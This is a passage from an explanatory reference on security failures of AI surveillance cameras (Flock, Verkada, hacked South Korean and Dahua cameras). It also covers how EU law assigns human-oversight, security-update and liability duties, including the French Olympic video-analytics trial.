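Flock faced similar criticism over a list of its cameras. In November 2025, a researcher, Joshua Michael, told the company that a flaw in its website let him retrieve the locations of 335,701 cameras. The company's own count is 120,000, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Flock fixed the flaw in January 2026, after Michael had published his findings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down*. Flock maintains that its cloud platform has never had a data breach. Michael replies that the company either kept quiet about his copy of the list or never noticed that he had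 made one.

### Flaws in Flock's devices

Seven weeks before the Condor streams became news, Gaines published a paper on weaknesses in Flock's plate readers, audio detectors and computing boxes. Several of these weaknesses are listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-59407* (2025), an entry on the site of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a secret key that Flock built into its plate readers' software along with the password protecting it. Every copy of that version would contain the same key, so someone who extracted it from one device would have it for every device running that version. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 in the register.

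Flock Safety (2025) replied that none of the flaws in the paper affected customers' ability to carry out their "public safety objectives", and that exploiting them required physical access to a device and detailed knowledge of its hardware. The 9.8 rating is evidence against the need for physical access, because flaws score that high only if an attacker can exploit them over a network. But scores can be wrong, particularly if the scorer works from a short description and has not tested the device.

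Even if Flock is right on both points, it has answered only the police's question. A camera with a serious flaw can still read plates accurately for the police while exposing the drivers it records. The need for physical access is also only a modest obstacle when the camera is on a roadside pole.

In September 2026, a group of hackers took a Flock camera down from above a road and copied its storage. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that they shared the files with 404 Media and Wired. According to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), they had found a key on the device that unlocked much of its video and many of its pictures, though the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. In 21 days the camera had taken about 1.6 million images of some 50,200 vehicles, and it still held 27,321 short clips. Flock had said that images stayed on its devices only briefly.

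A former Secret Service cybercrime expert judged that the theft did not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*). Flock called the removal illegal and said nobody had reported the weakness through its official channel.

Flock Safety has since tightened some of its security. Its *Flock Security Testing 2026* says that an outside firm, Bishop Fox, tested its systems and that Flock has fixed the critical and high-severity findings. The company also made a second login factor compulsory in August 2026. Until then, 3% of its police customers had declined to use one, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*. Because agencies search one another's cameras, a password stolen from just one of those departments could have exposed drivers in towns whose own police used a second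 factor.

### 120,000 cameras in South Korea

On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people for breaking into about 120,000 network cameras in homes and businesses. Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025) gives the police's counts for the four suspects as 63,000, 70,000, 15,000 and 136, which add up to about 148,000. The police have not explained the difference. Most likely, different suspects broke into some of the same cameras, which would have been counted more than once. Police do not believe that the four worked together, but an officer told the Korea Herald that hackers often return to a camera that someone has already broken into.

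Two of the suspects edited the footage into 1,193 sexually exploitative videos and sold them on a foreign website for cryptocurrency worth about 53 million won. Their videos made up about 62% of everything uploaded to the site in a year. The other two stored footage, but police found no evidence that they had passed it on.

The break-ins took little skill. Jo (2025) reports in *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk* that the cameras' passwords were repeated characters or simple sequences, and that only one suspect had a background in information technology. Some cheap models need no password.

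By the time the arrests became public, police had visited, called or written to 58 of the places where people had been filmed. Victims can be hard to find. *Real-Time Network Attack Detection and APP Implementation for Wi-Fi Based IP Cameras* (2025), a Korean engineering paper, notes that investigators often cannot trace a leaked video to a network address, so the people in it never learn of the leak.

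A strong password would have protected most of these cameras, but it isn't always enough. In June and July 2026, attackers took over more than 14,500 cameras made by Dahua, most of them in Ukraine and Russia, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026). The attackers used old software flaws on 1,923 of the cameras to add a hidden account that kept working after the owner changed the password.

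### Four kinds of harm

The best-documented harm is strangers watching people through the cameras. This happened at Verkada customers' sites and in South Korean homes, and the attackers in the Dahua case also captured pictures. The known viewers of Flock's Condor cameras are the researchers and journalists who reported the problem, but others could have watched before them.

So far, these cases have shown only that evidence could be altered or suppressed. Verkada found no sign that the hackers had changed or deleted stored video. Flock's open control panels could have allowed someone to interfere with recordings, but nobody has reported that this happened. The possibility alone can still cause trouble in court. If a defendant asks whether a stranger could have edited a clip, the police need a log of every access and a hash of the original file to answer.

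An intruder might also change what the model reports. Gaines showed that he could install his own software on a second-hand Flock camera. On a working camera, such software could ignore a particular car. It could probably also report a car that was never there, but only by sending false pictures, because Flock reads the plates on its servers. None of the cases here involved such tampering, though it could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that the stolen Flock camera had once mistaken a flag patch on a motorcyclist's clothing for a number plate. Remote attestation could reveal altered software, and Verkada did something similar after its breach when it compared the software on every customer device with approved versions.

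Hackers already use cameras to attack other computers. Japan's Miyagi Prefectural Police warned in *学校等の防犯カメラが狙われています！* (2024) that malicious software had infected security cameras at schools and that criminals were using them for cyberattacks. An owner may not notice, because the camera can keep recording as usual. At Verkada, the hackers sent simple commands to 25 cameras at six organisations. They told reporters that this access could in some cases have let them move into customers' own networks (Fortune, 2021), but Verkada found no evidence that they had done so.

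### Who could have fixed the faults

| Fault | Who could have fixed it | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verkada's exposed server and its powerful credentials | Verkada | Patients, pupils, staff and others on camera |
| Flock's open video streams | Flock, which owns and maintains the devices | People filmed in parks, streets and car parks |
| Keys stored on Flock's devices | Flock | Drivers and pedestrians whose pictures a thief can unlock |
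| Guessable passwords in South Korea | The maker, by refusing them; the installer, business or householder, by changing them | People filmed at home or as customers |
| Flaws in Dahua's cameras | Dahua; owners could install updates and switch off unneeded remote access | People on camera |
| Infected school cameras in Japan | Probably the school or its installer, with updates and a new password | The targets of the attacks |

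Verkada's and Flock's customers could do little except switch the cameras off. Cloudflare switched off the cameras in all its offices as soon as it heard of the Verkada breach. It could do without them because the offices had been closed for nearly a year. A psychiatric hospital that relies on cameras to keep patients safe would find it much harder to switch them off.

Camera makers can prevent weak passwords such as "1234" in every home by rejecting them during set-up, though a householder who chooses one bears some responsibility. South Korea relied on voluntary certification, which costs the equivalent of $40,600 to $135,400. Jo reports that only 13 of about 3,000 domestic makers of connected devices applied in the first half of 2025. None of the Chinese firms that make nearly 80% of the cameras sold in South Korea had obtained certification. British law already bans easily guessed default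 passwords, and the South Korean government is now preparing to require certified cameras in places such as gyms, hospitals and postnatal care centres.

Owners still have security work that nobody else can do. Miyagi Prefectural Police's *Cyber News* (2025) asks them whether they have changed the original password and installed updates, whether the maker still supports the camera, and whether it needs an internet connection. Such advice has limits. In the Dahua case, even an owner who removes the hidden account remains at risk until Dahua changes how its servers issue recovery codes for forgotten passwords.

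The people on camera could not fix any of these faults. A Pilates student cannot check the studio's camera password, and a patient in a psychiatric ward may not be free to leave.

### Whether processing on the device is safer

Keeping footage on the camera is meant to limit breaches like Verkada's. Kim Yong-dae, a security professor at the South Korean university KAIST, told the Korea Herald that one compromised cloud server can expose huge amounts of footage at once. If the footage never reaches the server, an attacker who breaks into it gets much less. But each camera then stores private video, often within reach of strangers.

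Suppose that a cloud service with 10,000 cameras has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them. That averages 100 exposed cameras a year, but typically there would be no breach for decades and then one that exposed every camera. Now suppose that the footage stays on the cameras and that each has an independent 1% chance each year of a break-in. The average is again 100 a year, but some cameras would be exposed every year. Local storage therefore reduces the expected number of exposed cameras only if each camera is harder to break into than the cloud service. A vendor with a good security team can probably protect one data centre better than 10,000 householders can protect their doorbell cameras.

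The example also assumes that break-ins at different cameras are independent. That assumption fails if the cameras all share a software flaw or a built-in key, because a single attacker may then reach thousands. The South Korean suspects reached thousands of cameras that had only weak passwords in common.

Keeping video on the device also protects it only if no one can fetch it through a central login. Verkada's cameras stored their own video, but the company's support tool gave access to them from anywhere, and moving the AI model onto the camera would not have changed that. Verkada would also have had to remove support staff's ability to request video, or encrypt it with keys that only the customer held. Ring's end-to-end encryption option does the latter, but customers who use it lose cloud AI features.

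Footage from Flock's plate readers can be exposed both in the cloud and on the camera. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials*, the stolen camera detected vehicles, people and plate-like shapes itself, then sent pictures to Flock's servers, which read the plates. Thousands of clips also remained on the camera. The theft exposed only about three weeks of footage from one stretch of road, whereas Verkada's hackers could choose remotely among thousands of sites.

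On-device processing is safer if the camera deletes each picture as soon as it has finished with it, accepts no connections from the open internet, and keeps its keys in protected hardware that releases them only to approved software, which secure boot can check. A camera that meets these conditions gives a thief very little, but it is also hard to audit. Finding out whom the model missed requires a random sample of clips, which someone would have to store and guard.

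## European Union law on who must oversee a device

Neither a patient filmed by a Verkada camera nor the hospital could do anything about the company's exposed server. European Union law aims to settle in advance who must act by assigning duties to companies and public bodies according to their roles. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. Most of the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027.

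A hypothetical example shows how the law divides the duties. One firm builds a face-matching model. A camera maker buys the model, installs it in its cameras and sells them under its own brand to a city, which puts 50 in its main railway station.

### Provider, supplier and deployer

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Here the provider is the camera maker, even though its engineers did not write the model. The city is the deployer, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an annotated copy of the Act, defines as a body "using an AI system under its authority". The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a family with a doorbell camera has none of a deployer's duties. Data protection law can still apply to the family, because the EU's highest court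 held in 2014 that using a home camera that covers a public street is not a purely household activity.

The firm that built the model is a supplier. It must agree in writing with the camera maker on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's consolidated text of that article. In the depot example that opened this reference, the model's supplier had never tested for moving headlights. Such an agreement would let the maker ask about those tests, but the supplier would have no results to share.

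A city can become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, it could become a provider by putting a "SafeCity" badge on the station's face-matching cameras or by setting up a passenger counter to look for wanted faces.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the first provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Failing to do so can now bring a fine. These duties do not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into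 a high-risk one. A firm that makes passenger counters has good reason to want this protection, since it never offered to support a police tool. The protection requires only a sentence in the manual, so cities are likely to find it often.

### Which cameras the oversight rules cover

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which recognise people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Draft Commission guidelines on the AI Act Service Desk give the example of software that identifies a suspected burglar from a security camera on private property. The high-risk category is therefore not limited to public places such as streets and stations, but it does not cover a gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport.

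Several of the devices in the earlier cases would probably fall outside the AI Act's human oversight requirement. A plate reader recognises vehicles, not bodies, and a gun detector classifies objects. The Act's lists of high-risk uses in policing and education include tools that assess the reliability of evidence and software that watches for cheating in exams, but they do not mention plate readers or gun detectors. If a European school had the system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, the maker might have no duty under the Act to design it for human oversight. Data protection law would still apply to the video.

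The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include face matching, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It did not change the articles on human oversight and deployers' duties.

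A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a camera model before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A shopping centre could therefore keep using a camera for years after the city's version of the same model has had to comply. The exemption spares makers from recertifying products that are already in use, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a mediocre design, because a significant change would make all the rules apply at once.

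### The design duty and the second check

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the product or tells the deployer which ones to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias.

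For the station cameras, this means at least a screen that shows both faces and the score, a way to reject a match, and a control that stops the matching. A maker would find it hard to defend a system that an automatic repair order can switch back on, as happened with Flock cameras in Eugene. But the stop requirement applies to the AI system, so the city could comply by stopping the face matching while the cameras kept recording.

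For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act gives the significant consequences of an incorrect match as the reason, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

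A second check could remove many errors. In the Metropolitan Police's early trials, the on-screen check let through 47% of the known false matches. If two people each let through that share and made their mistakes independently, about 22% would get past both. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the second person can see the first one's answer. According to the Act's explanation, automatic log entries are a sufficient record of the two checks. A system that just counts two clicks on the same screen might therefore comply, although hiding the first answer would take almost no effort.

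The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. A shopping centre would therefore always need two people, while the police might need only one. Speed is a fair reason for this exception when officers are looking for an abducted child. In a routine search for a wanted person, though, it would remove the check even though a mistake could send officers to the wrong person. A national law could limit the exception to emergencies and require the second check as soon as possible afterwards.

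### What the city itself has to do

The city must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The city must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system works. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. The Omnibus weakened a separate duty to train staff, so employers no longer have to guarantee a particular level of AI knowledge. The requirement for competent overseers still applies.

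*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against offering an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened. At the station, the city might name the supervisor on each shift and instruct her to stop the matching after two false matches in an hour. An inspector could then compare the instruction with the log.

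If the city has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The cases of Evanston and Eugene show that a city's ability to do this depends on its contract. A city that can stop its cameras only by asking the vendor may have no reliable way to suspend them when the law requires it.

The city must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. For remote identification, the logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the match. Six months is short enough that an agency keeping logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence of the Ventura County searches before anyone discovered them. The list does not mention changes to settings, the record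 that was missing in Ventura County, although a more general duty to log events that bear on risk may cover them. If the logs are on the maker's servers, the maker has a matching duty to keep them, so the city needs a contractual right to read them.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as layered, with providers setting the boundaries of the system and deployers carrying the operational responsibility. Wang argues that the body that bears the consequences of an action should make the final decision about it, because a provider rarely knows enough about the local situation. This argument suits the decision to question a traveller at the station much better than it suits the design of the alert screen, because the city can hardly change that design.

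### When police may identify people

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with three exceptions. They may do so to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that permits such uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an urgent case, police can start before they have approval but must request it within 24 hours.

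Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives two examples of what remains forbidden. Police may not use live recognition to identify a shoplifter, and they may not set up cameras at a busy festival to see which potential criminals turn up. London's use of live recognition would have difficulty meeting these rules because the Metropolitan Police approves its own deployments and its watchlists include people who are only subject to court orders.

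The ban would be harder to apply to a private network like Project NOLA. The network would probably be acting on behalf of the police if they sent it pictures and asked for live alerts, but its lawyers could argue otherwise if it chose the names itself and phoned the police with a match. A shop that scans faces to protect its own stock is outside this ban, but it is still using a high-risk system and needs a legal basis under data protection law.

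Searches of recorded footage are subject to looser limits, which start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027. Police who want to find a particular suspect or convicted person in recordings need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, before the search or within 48 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document each use in the police file and report annually. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Under these rules, a detective in the New Orleans phone theft could have identified the thief from his face without authorisation, but would have needed it for the later search for where the named man had been.

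### Security updates and payment for injuries

The Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on the manufacturer of a connected product, here the camera maker. From 11 December 2027, new cameras must be secure by default, and the maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. This support must last as long as buyers can expect to use the camera, usually at least five years, and the maker must state the end date at the time of sale. It must also take care that components from other firms, such as the AI model, do not weaken the camera's security.

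The reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers cameras already on sale. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. Under these rules, Verkada's customers might not have received a warning any sooner in 2021, because the 24 hours begin only when the maker becomes aware of the problem, and Verkada learned of the breach late.

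The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. If the defect is in the AI model, the injured person can also claim against the firm that built the model.

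Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that a product had probably not been defective when it left the factory. The new Directive removes this defence for defects within the manufacturer's control, including those caused by software updates or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still update a camera therefore remains liable for defects those updates cause.

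The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself to support a claim. If a faulty update makes an automatic gate close on a cyclist and break her wrist, she can claim compensation. A traveller whom police question for an hour after a false match probably cannot, unless the stop caused a medically recognised injury. The most common harms in the earlier cases therefore fall under data protection, equality and police law.

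| Duty in the station example | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain approval for live police identification | City's police | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | Camera maker | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Compensate people whom a defect injures | Camera maker; also the model firm if its model is defective | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
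| Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Camera maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Give the maker the information and access it needs | Model firm | 2 December 2027 |
| Appoint overseers, monitor, suspend if necessary and keep logs | City | 2 December 2027 |
| Supply security updates | Camera maker | 11 December 2027 |

### The French trial

France began testing legally required human control before the AI Act was adopted. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, let police, fire services and the security staff of the transport operators SNCF and RATP run AI on video from cameras and drones. They could use it only at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or other serious threats to people's safety. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025.

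A decree limited the software to detecting eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the permitted direction, entry into closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires. The law banned face recognition and any other biometric identification. A prefect, the state's representative in the area, had to authorise each use for a limited period.

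An alert could only draw attention to an event and could not by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual. The people running the software had to keep control of it throughout and be able to interrupt it at any time. These conditions would have prevented some of the problems described earlier, because the operator could not add a ninth kind of alert by changing a setting, and a named official was responsible for each authorisation.

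An evaluation committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely with the operator, the setting and the position of the cameras. The software was best at detecting people who entered closed areas or moved in the wrong direction, probably because these events are easy to define as somebody crossing a line on the picture. It was less consistent at measuring crowd density and had difficulty with crowd movements, which are hard to define.

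At SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. The committee classed 62% as false and only 21 alerts as relevant. In the remaining 80 or so, the software had apparently found a real object that needed no response. For each relevant alert, staff looked at about 12 that were false or needed no response. Human control can prevent a bad alert from causing a station evacuation, but somebody still has to look at the alert. The figures don't measure how many abandoned bags the software missed.

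In spring 2025, parliament voted to extend the trial to March 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it had too little to do with the bill's original subject. The Council did not rule on the surveillance itself. The law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps then extended the trial to the end of 2027. The committee's results support extending the trial much better for closed areas than for abandoned bags.

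Because the French software does not identify anyone, most of its uses would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The duty to keep it under human control came from a national law that expires when the trial ends.

### A feature that arrives in an update

The city might buy its station cameras only to count passengers, and the maker might add face matching through an update 18 months later. Ring raises the same problem in the home when it adds features remotely.

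If the maker offers the new feature for identifying people, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Before supplying the feature, it must complete a conformity assessment, the formal process for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. As soon as the city uses the feature, it takes on a deployer's duties, including the second check and the logs. If the maker supplies a general matching tool with a clear instruction not to use it on faces, and the city uses it on faces anyway, the city becomes the provider. The maker would then not have to give the city documentation.

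The city should be able to refuse the feature and still receive security fixes. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. Without that rule, a city that did not want face matching might have to leave a known flaw in all 50 cameras. A maker could still argue that separate updates were not feasible for its product, so the city should also require them in its contract.

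The legal consequences are harder to determine when an update replaces the model behind a feature that the city already uses, because they depend on whether the update is a substantial modification. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment.

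The provider can therefore write a narrow first assessment and repeat the work after each major update, or write a broad one that covers many future changes. A broad assessment saves everyone time if it sets real limits, such as a maximum rate of false matches for each group of people. If it only anticipates "improved models", it could cover almost anything. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count. CERRE, the think tank behind the paper, had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules. But a city would benefit too, because it could check a maker's claim that an update was routine.

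Checking each product separately can also miss dangers that arise when products are used together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one company improves a model that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second company's alarm uses that score to set its thresholds, so the alarm may become less reliable even though the alarm itself has not changed. The same could happen at the station if the new face model used a different scale and another firm's alert software kept the old threshold. Each firm could truthfully report that its own product met the rules. Somebody, in practice usually the city, has to test the combined system after every update.

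The maker's liability for an injury, at least, is simpler. If the update makes the camera dangerous, the maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the camera was safe when it was sold.

### A model the city retrains

Suppose the city already uses face matching and retrains the model on its own footage because the station's poor light causes errors. Retraining on new data may affect compliance, and if it amounts to a substantial modification, the city becomes the provider. It must then carry out the new assessment, write the technical documentation and take over the design duty in Article 14, which few cities have the staff to do.

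If the maker planned for local retraining and set limits on it in its own assessment, however, changes within those limits are not substantial, and the maker remains the provider. The city therefore needs to know the limits before it starts retraining and to measure afterwards whether the changes stayed within them.

At a station where 90% of passers-by belong to group A and 10% to group B, a system might raise 10 false matches per 100,000 people in each group before retraining, then 6 for group A and 20 for group B afterwards. The overall rate would fall from 10 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4, an improvement of about a quarter if only the average were reported. Yet people in group B would be twice as likely as before to be stopped by mistake. If the maker's assessment had allowed no more than 12 false matches per 100,000 people in any group, the retrained model would exceed that limit, and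 using it could make the city the provider.

To find this out, the city has to record sensitive facts such as ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Omnibus now allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to check for it. The processing must be strictly necessary and subject to strict safeguards, including deletion of the data once the bias has been corrected. A provider of a high-risk system, however, must examine its data for biases that could harm people. The city therefore has the strictest duty to check for bias only after it has become a provider, but it needs the results of that check to know whether it has become one.

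Retraining can also affect the exemption for older systems. If the city's cameras are exempt because the maker first sold that model before December 2027, a significant change to the design ends the exemption. Routine retraining to adapt to the lighting conditions might not count as significant, but neither the city nor the maker can be sure until the Commission or a court decides what does.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a change that the maker authorises remains within the maker's control. A maker that sells the city a retraining tool would therefore struggle to deny responsibility for what the tool does. If the city's engineers extract the model and alter it without permission, responsibility for the altered product can pass to the city. Because the maker's consent matters under both laws, a city should get it in writing, along with the limits on retraining.

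### Whether a legal duty to oversee can do harm

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that they were seriously flawed. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies can then do harm, since an agency can defend a weak system by pointing to the official who had the final say, and that official takes the blame if the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

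The station supervisor would fit the description. If she approves a false match, the log contains her name and the time, but it may not show that the maker set a low threshold, that she had 15 seconds to decide, or that the picture on her screen was too small. There would then seem to be no accountability gap, merely because there was someone to blame.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that better systems may be harder to supervise, because people who trust a machine are less likely to notice when it fails. It criticises Article 14 for not seriously addressing this problem. That is somewhat too harsh, since Article 14 does mention automation bias, although being aware of this bias doesn't remove it.

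Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it before anyone uses it, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to give the supervisor training, authority and support. If the screen hides the watchlist photograph or offers no way to reject a match, the provider has broken the law even if the supervisor was careless. High-risk systems must also meet separate requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, so a provider cannot use the supervisor as an excuse for a poor model. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that specialists do not think oversight can manage every risk.

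How convincing this is depends on what inspectors accept as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the station's system has a stop button and that the supervisor attended a course, but it would give the same result whether she caught nine in ten false matches or one in ten. If inspectors accepted a checklist alone, Green's objection would be largely right.

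Article 14 places the burden on the provider, which could test human oversight before selling the system. It could have people with ordinary training review several hundred matches at realistic speed, including some known to be false. If they approved 40 of 100 false matches, the provider would have to improve the screen, raise the threshold, allow more time or stop offering the system for that use. The city could repeat a smaller version of the test at the station, under real lighting and workload. The cost of such tests would weigh most on small providers, but a provider that can't show that people catch the system's errors has little basis for calling their approval a safeguard.
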